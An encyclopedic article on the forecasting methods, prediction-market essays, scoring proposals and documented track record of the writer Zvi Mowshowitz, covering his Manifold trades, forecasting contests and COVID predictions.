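# Zvi Mowshowitz's forecasting: methods, bets and track record

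## How Mowshowitz judges prediction markets and forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He puts probabilities on elections, epidemics and the course of artificial intelligence, bets on some of them, and publicly disputes other people's probabilities. He came to forecasting through games. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering on its professional tour and later designed a card game of his own. He made a living from sports betting, where he placed bets but also set odds and watched the customers, and then from trading alongside people he ranks among the best traders in the world. When someone gives a probability, he tends to ask first whether he would bet against it.

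### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The simplest contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 60 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 60% likely expects to gain by buying, and anyone who thinks it is less likely expects to gain by selling. The price settles where the two sides balance, and observers can read 60 cents as a 60% probability.

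That reading fails when the money staked gains or loses value with the event. Mowshowitz's *Prediction Markets: When Do They Work?* (2018) opens with a case from Augur, a betting platform on which people staked Ether, a cryptocurrency. In July 2018 Ether cost $480, and a contract that paid if it ended the year above $500 traded at 74%. Mowshowitz guessed that Ether might be worth about three times as much if it finished above $500 as if it finished below. On that guess, an even chance justifies a price of 75%, because three quarters of a coin's expected value lies in the outcome where the contract pays. A price of 74% then implies a true chance of about 49%. A bet on nuclear war has the same problem in a more extreme form, because the winner has no obvious way to collect.

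Several sites recur in Mowshowitz's forecasting. PredictIt takes small real-money bets on American politics, while Polymarket and Kalshi take much larger ones on almost anything. On Manifold, users write the questions themselves and trade mostly in play money called mana, written M. Metaculus collects and scores probability forecasts but has no trading. In 2024 Manifold announced a partial move toward real money, through a "sweepstakes" model meant to fit gambling law. According to *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), its growth and revenue had been unimpressive. Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the idea that markets need real stakes to be accurate. He has sold forecasting markets for 25 years, so he has an interest in the answer.

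### Five conditions for a working market

A prediction market's price is informative only if enough people trade. Mowshowitz's 2018 essay is mostly about what keeps people from trading, and lists five conditions that affect whether they do. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of prediction markets, responded by bringing up subsidies. That August, in *Subsidizing prediction markets*, Mowshowitz (2018) revisited the five conditions to examine which failures subsidies could fix.

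A market needs an exact definition of the outcome that covers even unlikely cases. A contract on Donald Trump winning the 2020 election has to specify in advance what happens if he dies between the vote and the inauguration. One of Augur's first contracts was on whether England would defeat Croatia in the World Cup, and its wording left unclear whether a win in extra time counted. (Sportsbooks usually go by regulation time.) When such a case comes up, people argue about the rules instead of the price, and some of them leave for good. Doubt about payment also discourages betting, because people who may never collect demand a huge edge before they bet. Mowshowitz considers careful rules the cheapest subsidy available. If the wording still turns out to be ambiguous, he wants the sponsor to pay both sides, though he admits that traders who have seen this happen once will argue for it every time.

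A market resolves when someone rules on whether the event happened, which determines which bets pay. Quick resolution matters because a bet locks up money. Bettors typically put about a tenth as much on a team's win total for the season as on one random game by that team, even though the season bet offers more scope for insight. Mowshowitz considers a wait of days, or a few weeks at most, tolerable. A liquid market reduces this problem because traders can get out whenever they like. Someone who buys at 50% can sell at 75% a year later instead of waiting twenty years for the result. A sponsor can also help by paying winners within seconds and by freeing money from bets that can no longer lose.

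A conditional contract stands only if a certain event happens; otherwise everyone gets their stake back. Futarchy, Hanson's scheme for making decisions by prediction market, depends on such contracts. For example, traders price next year's GDP on the condition that a tax bill passes, and policymakers act on that price. When a bet is voided, the trader has wasted work and left capital idle. Mowshowitz knew this from baseball, where he used to bet on whether the day's home teams would together outscore the away teams. Other bettors used crude rules of thumb and he had a large edge, but rain at a single ballpark could void the whole bet, sometimes after he had locked in a profit. He kept betting because he got his money back within a day, but he moved it elsewhere when funds were tight. A contract that ties up money for a year and has a 90% chance of being voided is far worse. For such contracts,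 he thinks a subsidy might work best if it paid traders for their time and capital when the condition fails.

Hidden information drives people out of prediction markets. An outsider would normally trade on a price that looks wrong, and so correct it. If insiders may be in the market, the outsider's first thought is that somebody knows something, and the sensible response is to walk away. The market then loses what outsiders would have contributed to the price, even though each insider's trade improves it. In the first season of the television show *Survivor*, the market on the winner disappeared after the production crew found out about it. In Mowshowitz's experience, this problem is an "outright veto" unless a market has a lot of ordinary volume to absorb it. It is also the most expensive problem to fix. A sponsor can publish the inside facts, or direct the subsidy toward outsiders so that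 they accept some losses to insiders.

He calls the last condition "Suckers at the Table". Traders expect to profit only if someone else has a reason to accept a bad price, such as an airline hedging against the cost of oil, a fan backing a team out of loyalty, a gambler who wants action, or someone who is mistaken. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same point in terms of fees. Skilled bettors must win enough from unskilled ones to cover the house's cut, and many prediction markets have too few unskilled bettors.

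Subsidies are the most direct way to give a market a sucker, someone other traders can expect to profit from, because the sponsor takes that role. Mowshowitz favors subsidizing a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell, with rules simple enough that everyone can see it will lose money. It might offer to buy $1,000 worth at 48% and to sell $1,000 worth at 53%. If someone buys 40% of what it has for sale, it raises both prices by 40% of the five-point gap, to 50% and 55%. The sponsor can lose at most what it costs to move the price all the way to 0% or 100%. He is warier of paying people by the amount they trade, because they will trade with themselves to collect the payments.

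He bases all this on experience and gives few figures. But his theory predicts that people who are free to bet on anything will bet mostly on sports, which meet all five conditions, and very little on the remote or conditional questions that interest economists.

### Scoring the forecaster

After writing about prediction markets, Mowshowitz published an essay in 2020 on how to evaluate people's predictions once the outcomes are known.

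A forecaster who gives eight events a 75% chance each, and sees six of them happen, has perfect *calibration* because events given 75% happened 75% of the time. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here each success scores 0.25², or 0.0625, and each failure 0.75², or 0.5625, for an average of 0.1875. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Each success here scores −0.29 and each failure −1.39, for an average of −0.56, and scores closer to zero are better.

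Mowshowitz divides the task of judging forecasts into "easy mode", where there are many independent predictions and market prices, or another sound baseline, to compare them with, and "hard mode", where there is a single event and no such baseline.

Profit is the obvious measure in easy mode. Mowshowitz gives it weight and doesn't count people who didn't bet, but it misleads in several ways. A strategy with a small chance of a huge loss can look brilliant for years. A few large bets can outweigh hundreds of small ones, and bets that look separate often depend on the same thing. Traders also make money without forecasting, through speed, haggling and other people's typing errors.

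Simulated trading removes some of that noise. Someone takes a published set of forecasts, applies a fixed betting rule, and checks whether it would have made money at the market's prices. Mowshowitz's friend Seth Burn does this to sports models with the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that maximizes long-run growth if the forecast is correct. Against a market at 50%, Kelly stakes a fifth of the bankroll on a forecast of 60% and four fifths on a forecast of 90%. Mowshowitz finds that too harsh on a model that ignores market prices, and prefers to bet one unit whenever the edge is big enough, rising to two or three. He wants someone other than the forecaster to run the test in real time, because a simulation on old data will exploit every error in the recorded prices and show huge profits. He thinks people miss that even an honest simulation rewards disagreeing with the market in the right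 direction, which is different from being accurate.

The log score rewards accuracy, since forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest beliefs. But a score is only meaningful for comparing forecasters on the same list of questions, and Mowshowitz warned that one extra surprise on the list can wipe out improvements spread across thousands of events. A reader objected that few people go beyond 99%, so a single miss lowers a score by at most about 4.6. Mowshowitz's warning still holds when the improvements are small, as they are in betting. Saying 52% instead of 50% when 52% is correct gains 0.0008 per event on average, so it takes nearly six thousand such gains to offset one miss at 99%.

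Mowshowitz treats calibration as a minimum, a sign that the person is trying to give real probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose that of the eight events above, four were certain and four were coin flips, two of which happened. A second forecaster who knew this would have said 100% four times and 50% four times. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better, with a Brier score of 0.125 and a log score of −0.35. People who choose their own questions can cheat even more easily by picking events whose odds they already know.

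### The Green Knight test

Mowshowitz's own standard is named after the Green Knight, who in Arthurian legend lets an opponent strike him on condition that he may strike back. The forecaster trades once at the market's price, and then the market trades the same amount against the forecaster at the forecaster's price. If the market is at 50% and the forecaster says 60%, the forecaster buys one contract at 50 cents and must then buy another at 60 cents, for an average of 55. A forecaster who says 90% pays 50 and 90 cents, for an average of 70.

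If *m* is the market price, *p* is a forecast above it and *q* is the true chance, the first contract earns *q* − *m* on average and the second earns *q* − *p*, so the total expected profit is 2*q* − *m* − *p*. This is positive only when *q* is above the midpoint of *m* and *p*, which means the true chance is closer to the forecast than to the market price. With the market at 50%, the expected profit on the two contracts is as follows.

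| True chance | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 cents | −40 cents |
| 60% | +10 cents | −20 cents |
| 75% | +40 cents | +10 cents |
| 90% | +70 cents | +40 cents |

In the row for a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who says 90% is right that the market is too low and makes 10 cents on the first contract, but loses 30 cents on the second, a loss that ordinary simulated trading misses.

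The bottom row shows a flaw in the Green Knight test when the stakes are always equal. The true chance is 90%, but the forecaster who said 60% earns more than the one who said 90%. Making the stake proportional to the size of the disagreement, *p* − *m*, fixes this. The expected profit becomes (*p* − *m*)(2*q* − *m* − *p*), which is exactly the amount by which the forecaster's expected Brier score beats the market's. In the bottom row, that is 0.16 for the forecast of 90% and 0.07 for the forecast of 60%.

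Mowshowitz expects nearly everyone, himself included, to fail this test unless they rely heavily on the market price to set their own. He says he has passed it convincingly once, outside derivatives pricing, but gives no details. A harder version keeps only the second trade, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge just breaks even.

### Hard mode, and the exchange with Scott Alexander

None of these measures helps much with a single election. For hard mode, Mowshowitz proposes questions instead of formulas. He asks how often the result would be the same if events were rerun from the day before, whether the forecaster's numbers moved consistently with the earlier ones when news arrived, and what unstated assumptions the forecast relied on.

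His main examples are the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, prediction markets went out of favor after 2016 because they got both wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that buying Leave or Trump at the market price was a great trade. But both votes were very close, and he thinks the roughly 25% chance that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump was a good number, and that anything from 20% to 40% would look reasonable in hindsight. In his view, people who called Trump's victory certain were further off than those who gave him a 25% chance. One reader replied that Brexit was different because the polls were almost tied, so there were no grounds for putting Leave below 40%.

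The essay responded to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who publishes yearly predictions and scores them by calibration, and went through his 2019 forecasts one at a time. Alexander accepted much of the criticism of calibration but said that calibration is still usable where no market exists, which is where he finds forecasts most valuable. His examples were whether a new virus will become a pandemic and whether he would be happier in a different job. He also doubted that anyone could grade old forecasts fairly. He now agreed with most of Mowshowitz's criticisms, but he argued that two people who both know the outcome will tend to agree with each other, regardless of who was right beforehand.

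Alexander had given Joe Biden a 20% chance of leading the Democratic field at the end of 2019, the same as he gave three other candidates, and Mowshowitz called that sloppy. Alexander replied that in December 2018 nobody knew whether Biden would run, that his number was above the market's, and that he had made good money betting on it. Mowshowitz conceded that the bet was good and added a check he had left out of the essay: seeing what a later price implies about an earlier one. The market had Biden at about 15% when his chance of running was about 70%, which implies about 21% if he ran. Once he did run, his price more than doubled, to over 30%. Since 70% of 30% is 21%, the original 15% was too low.

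The check is the best answer in the exchange to the charge of hindsight because it uses no knowledge of who won, but it requires a market. Elsewhere Mowshowitz conceded the point about hindsight, saying he could not be sure he was "playing fair" about Trump's renomination. He suggested writing down the reasoning along with the number, so that a forecaster can later count a lucky success as an error. He also agreed that forecasting is more useful where there are no markets, and he recommended the blind forecast, a probability written down before looking at any market on the question. He said he often made such forecasts himself.

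### Sports betting and the new real-money markets

In 2018 Mowshowitz described sports betting as the closest thing to a true prediction market. In November 2024, in *The Online Sports Gambling Experiment Has Failed*, he called its legal spread onto American phones "a huge mistake", though he had hoped it would turn out well. He was persuaded by new working papers, above all one by Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues, who compared states that legalized sports betting with states that did not and found about 28% more bankruptcies in those that did. Mowshowitz calculated that this meant roughly one bankruptcy for every $70,000 the sportsbooks won from ordinary customers, and he put the social cost of each bankruptcy at $200,000. He was skeptical of an effect that large, but said a much smaller one would still be enough to condemn the industry. He would require people to place any sizable bet in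 person, or at least to face some other obstacle or delay. Alexander, whose first instinct is to favor liberty in such matters, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2024* that he found the case convincing.

Mowshowitz exempted most other prediction markets from his criticism of sports betting. He wrote that sports are tied into everyday life and its media, that bets on them pay off quickly, and that there is something to bet on every day. Two of those features are on his 2018 list of what makes a market thrive, so by his later account, some of what attracts traders also helps ruin some of them. He also complained that phone sportsbooks throw out customers who show skill. A bookmaker that does this loses bets that would make its prices more accurate.

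The exemption covers less than it may seem to. In January 2026 Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts the Kalshi figure at roughly 90%. This is about what one would expect from the five conditions. The evidence on the hidden information condition is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that a new Polymarket account had bet $30,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before it happened, and Computational Complexity mentions an American soldier who used classified knowledge. People still trade billions of dollars a month on these sites. But Mowshowitz had allowed that enough ordinary volume might override the veto, and site-wide totals cannot show whether careful traders now avoid the questions where insiders are likely.

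Mowshowitz was no less critical of gambling by April 2026, when he called the industry "out of control" in *Monthly Roundup #41* and was unsurprised by reports of insider trading on the Iran war by people in the Trump administration. In the same post he played with the idea of filling the last places in a college basketball tournament by betting odds, because gamblers know which teams are actually good. He has greatly changed his view of what betting does to many bettors since 2018, but he still trusts the odds.

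## Yearly trades against published odds, and their results

Mowshowitz goes through Scott Alexander's yearly questions and says publicly whether he would buy, sell or hold at the published probability, as he asks other forecasters to do. "Sell to 70%" means he would keep selling until the price fell to 70%.

In 2021 Mowshowitz's trades were hypothetical, because he was responding to Alexander's probabilities and Alexander was not offering to bet. In 2022 he also followed Alexander's rules, which allowed five minutes per question and no checking of prediction markets until he had settled on his own probability. By 2023 every question had a live market on Manifold, and he could trade for mana.

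### How a trade works

One of the 2023 questions was whether Joe Biden would be the leading candidate for the Democratic nomination at the end of the year. Mowshowitz first noted that this was different from whether Biden would win the nomination in 2024. PredictIt gave Biden a 62% chance of winning it, and Mowshowitz split the other 38% evenly between Biden withdrawing, for health or legal reasons, and Biden losing the primaries. He counted 60 of the 62 points, because Biden would almost certainly be ahead in December if he was going to win. He counted only 7 of the 19 points for withdrawal, because most withdrawals would come before December, and 13 of the 19 for a primary loss, because Biden would probably still start the election year as the favorite even if he later lost. The total was 80%, which Mowshowitz raised to a fair price of about 83% because he thought PredictIt's 62% was too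 low.

He then bought M250 of the contract, which raised Manifold's price to 80%, and stopped. He usually stops before the price reaches his own estimate, because the market's price is evidence that he may be wrong and because prices on Manifold fluctuate enough that he expects to buy more cheaply later.

A year later, Mowshowitz reviews whether the reasoning behind each trade was sound. He won M132 on Biden and was happy with his calculation. He also won M24 by betting that Finland would join NATO, but he criticized his reasoning on that trade. He had assumed that Finland and Sweden would insist on joining together, and had not considered whether Finland might join alone, as it did.

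### The 2021 scores

After 2021 ended, a reader scored Alexander, Mowshowitz and the prediction markets on 19 of that year's questions. Alexander's average Brier score was 0.20, Mowshowitz's 0.16 and the markets' 0.14.

With 19 questions, one or two can decide the ranking. More than half of Mowshowitz's lead over Alexander comes from the question of whether the Dow Jones index would end the year above 37,500. Alexander said 70%, Mowshowitz sold to 20%, and the index finished around 36,500. More than half of the markets' lead over Mowshowitz comes from the question of whether Biden's approval rating would be above 50% at the end of the year. Alexander said 80% and Mowshowitz held, while the markets were at 61%. The rating ended the year well below 50%, and Mowshowitz later called his reasoning, that Democrats would approve of Biden no matter what, "simply wrong".

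The reader also had to guess some of Mowshowitz's numbers. Mowshowitz pointed out that "buy to 60%" means he thinks the chance is at least 60%, and that on many questions he had not looked at a market. But the selection of questions favored him. Only three of the 19 were directly about COVID (the vaccination rate, vitamin D and the AstraZeneca vaccine), and none were about case counts, where he did worst. He acknowledged this and gave his year an overall "lousy grade", which is harsher than the reader's figures suggest.

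Mowshowitz later second-guessed two political calls from that list. He lowered Andrew Yang's chance of becoming mayor of New York from the published 80% to 70%, matching PredictIt. Yang lost, and Mowshowitz decided the market had been foolish and he should have gone to 60% or lower. He left the chance of California recalling its governor, Gavin Newsom, unchanged at 5%. Newsom survived, and Mowshowitz made money on the question at PredictIt, but he later thought the true risk had been between 10% and 20% and doubted he had had an edge.

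### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Alexander's 2021 list gave a 20% chance of a major flare-up in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Mowshowitz sold to 15%, and no flare-up occurred that year. When he reviewed the question early in 2022, the crisis on the border had begun. He attributed it to standard posturing and did not expect any fighting, though he acknowledged that such situations occasionally go wrong. Russia invaded on February 24. In *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that he had thought an invasion unlikely until days before, and called this one of his worst recent mistakes.

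Mowshowitz published new forecasts within a week of the invasion, in *Ukraine Post #1*. Metaculus gave Kyiv a 69% chance of falling by April 1. He argued that the Russian plan seemed to require the city to have fallen already, so each day it held out should have sharply raised its chance of holding until April. If that chance was still only one in three after such good news, he reasoned, it must have been one in ten or less before. He thought it more likely that Metaculus was slow to update, because it averages everyone's standing forecasts and few people revise theirs. He entered a 55% chance that Kyiv would fall by the deadline, and the city held.

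He also did better than Metaculus on whether the United Nations would condemn the invasion (he would have bought from 72% to 80%) and whether five million refugees would leave Ukraine (his 40% against Metaculus's 32%). He did worse on whether Russia would invade another country in 2022 (20% against 10%) and slightly worse on whether Vladimir Putin would stay in power (70% against 75%). Metaculus gave Russia a 69% chance of controlling three of six major Ukrainian cities by June. Mowshowitz thought that should be substantially higher to be consistent with the number on Kyiv, but Russia took only two. Most of these adjustments were small, and someone who had copied Metaculus would not have done much worse.

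The invasion was also one of the questions in Alexander's first forecasting contest, in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events of 2022. Mowshowitz was wrong about the invasion, the biggest event on the list, but according to Astral Codex Ten (2023) he came 54th, ahead of 89% of the field. The median *superforecaster*, a person selected for high accuracy in past tournaments, was ahead of 84%, and Alexander finished near the middle. Prediction markets beat 506 of the 508 contestants, though contestants could spend only five minutes on a question and traders had no time limit. The contest provides the clearest outside ranking of Mowshowitz, and it puts him at about the level of a good superforecaster.

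### Thirty wins and twelve losses

Mowshowitz's best result came in 2023. He made or lost money in 42 of the Manifold markets and came out ahead in 30. His average win and average loss both happened to be M185, so he finished the year more than M3,000 up. Going by the prices when he first traded, he should have won about 58% of the time, but he won 71%.

At 58%, the expected number of wins in 42 markets is about 24. If the markets were independent, the standard deviation would be about 3, so 30 wins is a little under two standard deviations above what the prices implied. Someone with no edge would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

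But the markets were not independent. He won M553 betting that Ron DeSantis would not be the Republican front-runner at the end of the year and M465 betting that Donald Trump would be, which is nearly the same bet. Several other bets depended on the war in Ukraine staying roughly where it was. If the 42 markets carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, luck alone would produce a 71% win rate about one time in nine.

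The count also includes every later trade in the same markets, which Mowshowitz concedes gave him an unfair advantage. He could add to a position when Manifold's price drifted the wrong way, or get out of a bad one. He bet M200 that Twitter's revenue would rise, then realized his mistake and hedged cheaply enough to lose only M10. He also staked M10 for tracking purposes on whether some other war would be deadlier than the one in Ukraine, admitting that he knew too little to bet. He raised his gain on that market from M2 to M50 by buying in December, when the price had not fallen fast enough. These trading gains are not evidence about his forecasts in February.

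His own verdict was "I assume I ran lucky."

Mowshowitz's profits also depended on the accuracy of the prices he traded against. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Alexander compared several forecasters on the fifty questions that Manifold had listed. Manifold's prices would have placed at the 89th percentile of human entrants, worse than the median guess of 150 randomly chosen participants. Metaculus placed at the 99.5th. Mowshowitz could see both sites' forecasts, and many of his wins came from moving Manifold toward Metaculus. These included his bets that Putin would stay in power, that Ukraine would not take Sevastopol or Luhansk, and that there would be no evacuation around a Ukrainian nuclear plant, which together won him about M600. When he moved the price away from Metaculus, on whether Trump would return to Twitter, he lost M300 because of a single tweet. Choosing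 which source to trust takes skill, but a trader who always sided with Metaculus would have made a good part of the same profit.

### What he bets on

Mowshowitz most often bets that something dramatic won't happen. He thinks that once somebody has written a question about a coup, a resignation or a bridge collapse, people picture the event and pay too much to bet on it. In 2023, when the market probability of an event was 25% or less and he bet that it was even less likely, he won almost every time.

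Very low prices also tend to be too high for another reason. Someone who bets against an event priced at 4% pays 96 cents to collect a dollar at the end of the year, which earns only about 4% even if the event is impossible. Traders who can do better elsewhere leave the price alone, so it stays near 4% even if nobody thinks the event is that likely. Mowshowitz tied up M100 for most of a year to win M4 this way on a question about nuclear weapons. He also uses the effect to correct his own forecasts. In 2024, his blind guess for a deadly clash between China and Taiwan was 5%, and Manifold's price was also 5%. He entered 4% on Metaculus because a market price in that range should be a little high.

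Betting against dramatic events brings small, steady gains in quiet years, and 2023 was a quiet year outside AI. The same habit led Mowshowitz to think that Russia was posturing. It also led him to bet against a Trump indictment, because he considered the question a typical case of people getting overexcited. Prosecutors indicted Trump four times, and Mowshowitz lost M195. He accepted that he had probably been wrong, but he still thinks betting no on this type of question is right.

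His biggest win came from reading the question closely. The question was whether China would *confirm* 25 million COVID cases. Everyone knew that the country had had far more, but the government had stopped reporting, and the chart that decided the question showed zero new cases. Mowshowitz reasoned that the chart would most likely keep showing zero. He staked M400 in all and won M941, more than a quarter of his net profit for the year. He wrote that the people on the other side "were asking the wrong question". He has made similar mistakes himself, losing M182 on augmented reality because he overlooked a product that counted. He says that a remarkably large share of his substantial losses on Manifold comes from misreading a question or missing something dumb.

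His largest loss was on inflation. In February 2023 Manifold gave a 27% chance that American inflation for the year would exceed the question's threshold. Professional forecasters expected about 3.1%, and the bond market implied a lower rate over the next five years. Mowshowitz expected something nearer 3.5%, because the Federal Reserve had been too optimistic for some time, so he bet that inflation would exceed the threshold. By June the price had dropped to 13%, and he doubled his bet. Inflation kept falling and he lost M430. He did not accept that he had been wrong, calling the 27% price "pretty bonkers" and the outcome fortunate. Alexander's figures give him some support, since how quickly inflation fell was among the results that most surprised the contestants. But the price had been moving against him for months when he increased his bet, and the market's forecast was closer to the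 outcome than his.

### Blind forecasts for 2024

Mowshowitz concluded from his 2023 results that he had been too timid. For 2024 he therefore began each question with a blind forecast, then traded on Manifold part of the way toward his own view, and finally entered a considered forecast on Metaculus. Anyone who wanted to score him could use the blind forecasts, the prices he traded to, or the Metaculus entries, which he asked people to use when comparing him with other forecasters.

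The table gives some of the main calls. The market price is Manifold's, except for the presidential election, where he used PredictIt.

| Question for 2024 | Blind | Market | Traded to | Metaculus entry | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins the presidency | 60% | 52% | no trade | 55% | No |
| Trump convicted of a felony before the election | 60% | 35% | 42% | 50% | Yes |
| Netanyahu stays prime minister all year | 25% | 53% | 50% | 40% | Yes |
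| Artemis II approaches the moon | 85% | 17% | 21% | 22% | No |
| US takes cannabis off Schedule I | 80% | 34% | 40% | 55% | No |
| Some presidential electors break their pledge | 50% | 27% | 33% | 38% | No |
| Khamenei ceases to lead Iran | 10% | 22% | 17% | 14% | No |
| Bitcoin rises over the year | 40% | 65% | 60% | 42% | Yes |

Mowshowitz's best call was Trump's conviction. He thought that the evidence was very strong and that juries tend to follow the law, and he noticed that Manifold's price was out of line with other markets. A New York jury convicted Trump in May.

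His worst blind forecast was on Artemis II, NASA's planned crewed flight around the moon, which he had first heard of a few minutes earlier. He looked up how often Apollo and Shuttle flights had succeeded and how long they had been delayed, a reasonable approach for a rocket close to launch but not for a mission still many months away. When he saw the market at 17%, he immediately lowered his forecast to 22%. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) records that the organizers removed the question on January 10, after NASA announced that the mission would not fly that year.

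He was more stubborn about Biden. When estimating the chance of a Biden-Trump debate, he gave Biden a 90% chance of being the nominee and called the market's 78% crazy. PredictIt had Biden at 76%, and Mowshowitz asked whether there had ever been "a more screaming buy". He had also sold Newsom for the nomination at 18% on PredictIt, because he thought other Democrats would run if Biden collapsed. Biden did badly in the June debate and withdrew in July. Newsom did not become the nominee either, so Mowshowitz was right about him. One withdrawal cannot show that 90% was too high, but Mowshowitz had named Biden's health as the main danger, and the traders he mocked had allowed more for it than he had.

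He gave the Democrats a 60% chance partly because he assumed that Biden would run and that the war between Israel and Hamas would end within the year. He also expected Netanyahu to fall once the war was over, despite his own rule against betting on a leader's removal. The war lasted all year, which hurt both forecasts, and Netanyahu stayed in office.

Twenty-six of the non-AI questions have a clear outcome, a known market price, a blind forecast and a Metaculus entry. The average Brier score on these questions is 0.24 for the blind forecasts, 0.20 for the Metaculus entries and 0.17 for the market prices. Looking at the market helped him a great deal, but he would have scored better still by copying its prices. He therefore fails the proportional-stakes version of his own Green Knight test on these questions.

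About half the gap between his entries and the market comes from two questions, on Bitcoin and the Shanghai stock index. He reasoned that Bitcoin can more than double but cannot fall below zero, so at a fair price it should fall more often than it rises. That reasoning is sound but limited, and Bitcoin more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024.

His opening trades gave a similar result. In 25 non-AI markets with clear outcomes, including those with nominal stakes, he took the winning side 12 times, while the prices implied about 14. Adding the 2023 results gives 42 wins in 67, compared with about 39 implied by the prices. That difference is well within the range of luck, even though his later trades improve the 2023 count.

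He did better compared with other people. Halfway through the year, *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024), on the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts, estimated final Brier scores by treating the current community forecast as correct. It put Mowshowitz's blind set at 0.183, the blogger's own forecasts at 0.176 and the community's original forecast at 0.167. The year turned out harder to predict than those estimates implied. According to Entropic Thoughts, the blogger's final score was 0.21, which still earned 138th place out of 2,087. On the 25 of the 26 questions above that appear in both men's lists, the blogger again scores 0.21, and Mowshowitz's Metaculus entries score 0.19. Those entries were therefore probably respectable by the standard of the contest, though he had seen Manifold's prices before he made them.

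Later contests add little to this record. Mowshowitz is not among the winners Alexander named for the 2024 contest, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369*, or for the 2025 contest, which had 2,975 entrants, in *Open Thread 419* (2026).

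## COVID forecasts and how they fared

Mowshowitz wrote about COVID-19 nearly every week for much of the pandemic. He says he saw it coming before the general public did, but he doesn't count his early forecasting as a success. He left New York City far too late, failed to warn people and failed to make much money, partly because his forecasts were bad by his own standards. On March 17, 2020, he said he wished he had sold everything and bet on a falling market, but he hadn't expected things to get this bad. A critic who later reviewed that month's posts found that they contained no predictions and came too late to count as a warning, so the claim that he was ahead of the public rests on his own account.

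Other good forecasters missed it too. Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) points out that on February 20 a team of superforecasters gave only a 3% chance to the spread that followed. Alexander concluded that the pandemic had been hard to predict, and Mowshowitz wrote that this excuse bothered him even more than the same excuse for Brexit and Trump.

### The April 2020 contest

In April 2020 Alexander published probabilities on 20 questions about the pandemic, most of them running to the end of the year. Mowshowitz and Bucky, another user of the forum LessWrong, forecast the same questions. Bucky did so without first looking at Alexander's numbers, while Mowshowitz looked at them and responded with his usual buy, sell or hold, which let him keep Alexander's number when he had nothing to add.

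Alexander scored the results in Astral Codex Ten with a logarithmic rule, adjusted so that answering 50% to every question earned zero. A perfect score was about 14, and scores had no lower limit. Mowshowitz came first, Alexander second and Bucky third. Alexander and Bucky finished below zero, and Mowshowitz finished above zero only after a late rule change.

The change was probably the ruling on whether people would still widely consider New York the worst-hit American city. Alexander leaned toward no, but Mowshowitz polled people on Twitter, who said yes, and Alexander accepted their answer. Mowshowitz had bought that question up to 95%. If we treat the prices he named as his probabilities, and use 1% for a question where he only said to "sell a lot", his total is about +0.8 if New York counts as a yes and −2.1 if it counts as a no. Alexander's total would also drop, from −0.5 to −2.7,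 so Mowshowitz is ahead either way.

Mowshowitz's whole lead over Alexander came from two questions. He lowered the chance that China would report 100,000 cases from 70% to 40% (it reported 95,963), and he lowered the chance that Alexander would go back to working at his office from 90% to 80%. The two men tied on the other 18 questions. Alexander said that a result on twenty questions could be a coincidence, but that given Mowshowitz's background this one wasn't, and that he would never bet against Mowshowitz.

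All three forecasters gave about a 90% chance that the San Francisco Bay Area's lockdown would end before the November election, and at least 80% that the winner of the election would be clear within a day. Alexander judged all three wrong on both questions, though the other two thought the lockdown question was ambiguous because restrictions had eased and then tightened again. Mowshowitz gave 90% on both and lost 3.2 points. A correct forecast at 90% gains only about 0.6 points, so it takes almost three of them to make up for one miss.

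When Mowshowitz reviewed his answers in 2021, he said his biggest mistake of the pandemic was underestimating what he calls the control system. People and governments take more care when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, so infections tend to level off instead of exploding or dying out. He had assumed that Californians would not tolerate restrictions past June if they saw no progress. In hindsight, he thought he should have given the lockdown at least a 25% chance of lasting until the election.

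Mowshowitz was better at finding contradictions in Alexander's numbers. Alexander gave himself a 30% chance of catching the virus and the United States a 50% chance of having fewer than 300,000 deaths. By Mowshowitz's estimate of how deadly the virus was, 300,000 deaths would mean that less than a tenth of the country had been infected. Alexander was unusually careful and lived in a region that was doing better than most, so 30% made little sense. Mowshowitz sold it down to 20%, and later decided this was still too high.

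### The weekly forecasts

Most of Mowshowitz's COVID forecasts were for only a week ahead. In his 2020 posts, he tabulated American tests, the share that came back positive, and deaths, with regional breakdowns. He then listed the previous week's forecast beside the actual result and made a new forecast. By 2022 he was forecasting cases and deaths.

The table has his checks from December 24, 2020, and from *Covid 7/21/22* (2022). The last column gives the error of a forecast of no change from the week before.

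| Measure | Forecast | Result | His error | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, December 2020 | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | +7% | 0% |
| Share positive, December 2020 | 13.1% | 13.7% | −0.6 points | +0.1 points |
| Deaths per day, December 2020 | 2,850 | 2,677 | +6% | about −8% |
| Cases, July 2022 | 750,000 | 770,000 | −3% | −4% |
| Deaths in the week, July 2022 | 2,450 | 2,453 | 0% | +18% |

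The −8% figure comes from his regional death counts, which add up to a somewhat lower national average than the 2,677 he reported. In December, he would have done better on tests and positivity by repeating the previous week's figures. In July 2022, he forecast a 15% drop in deaths, which was almost exactly right.

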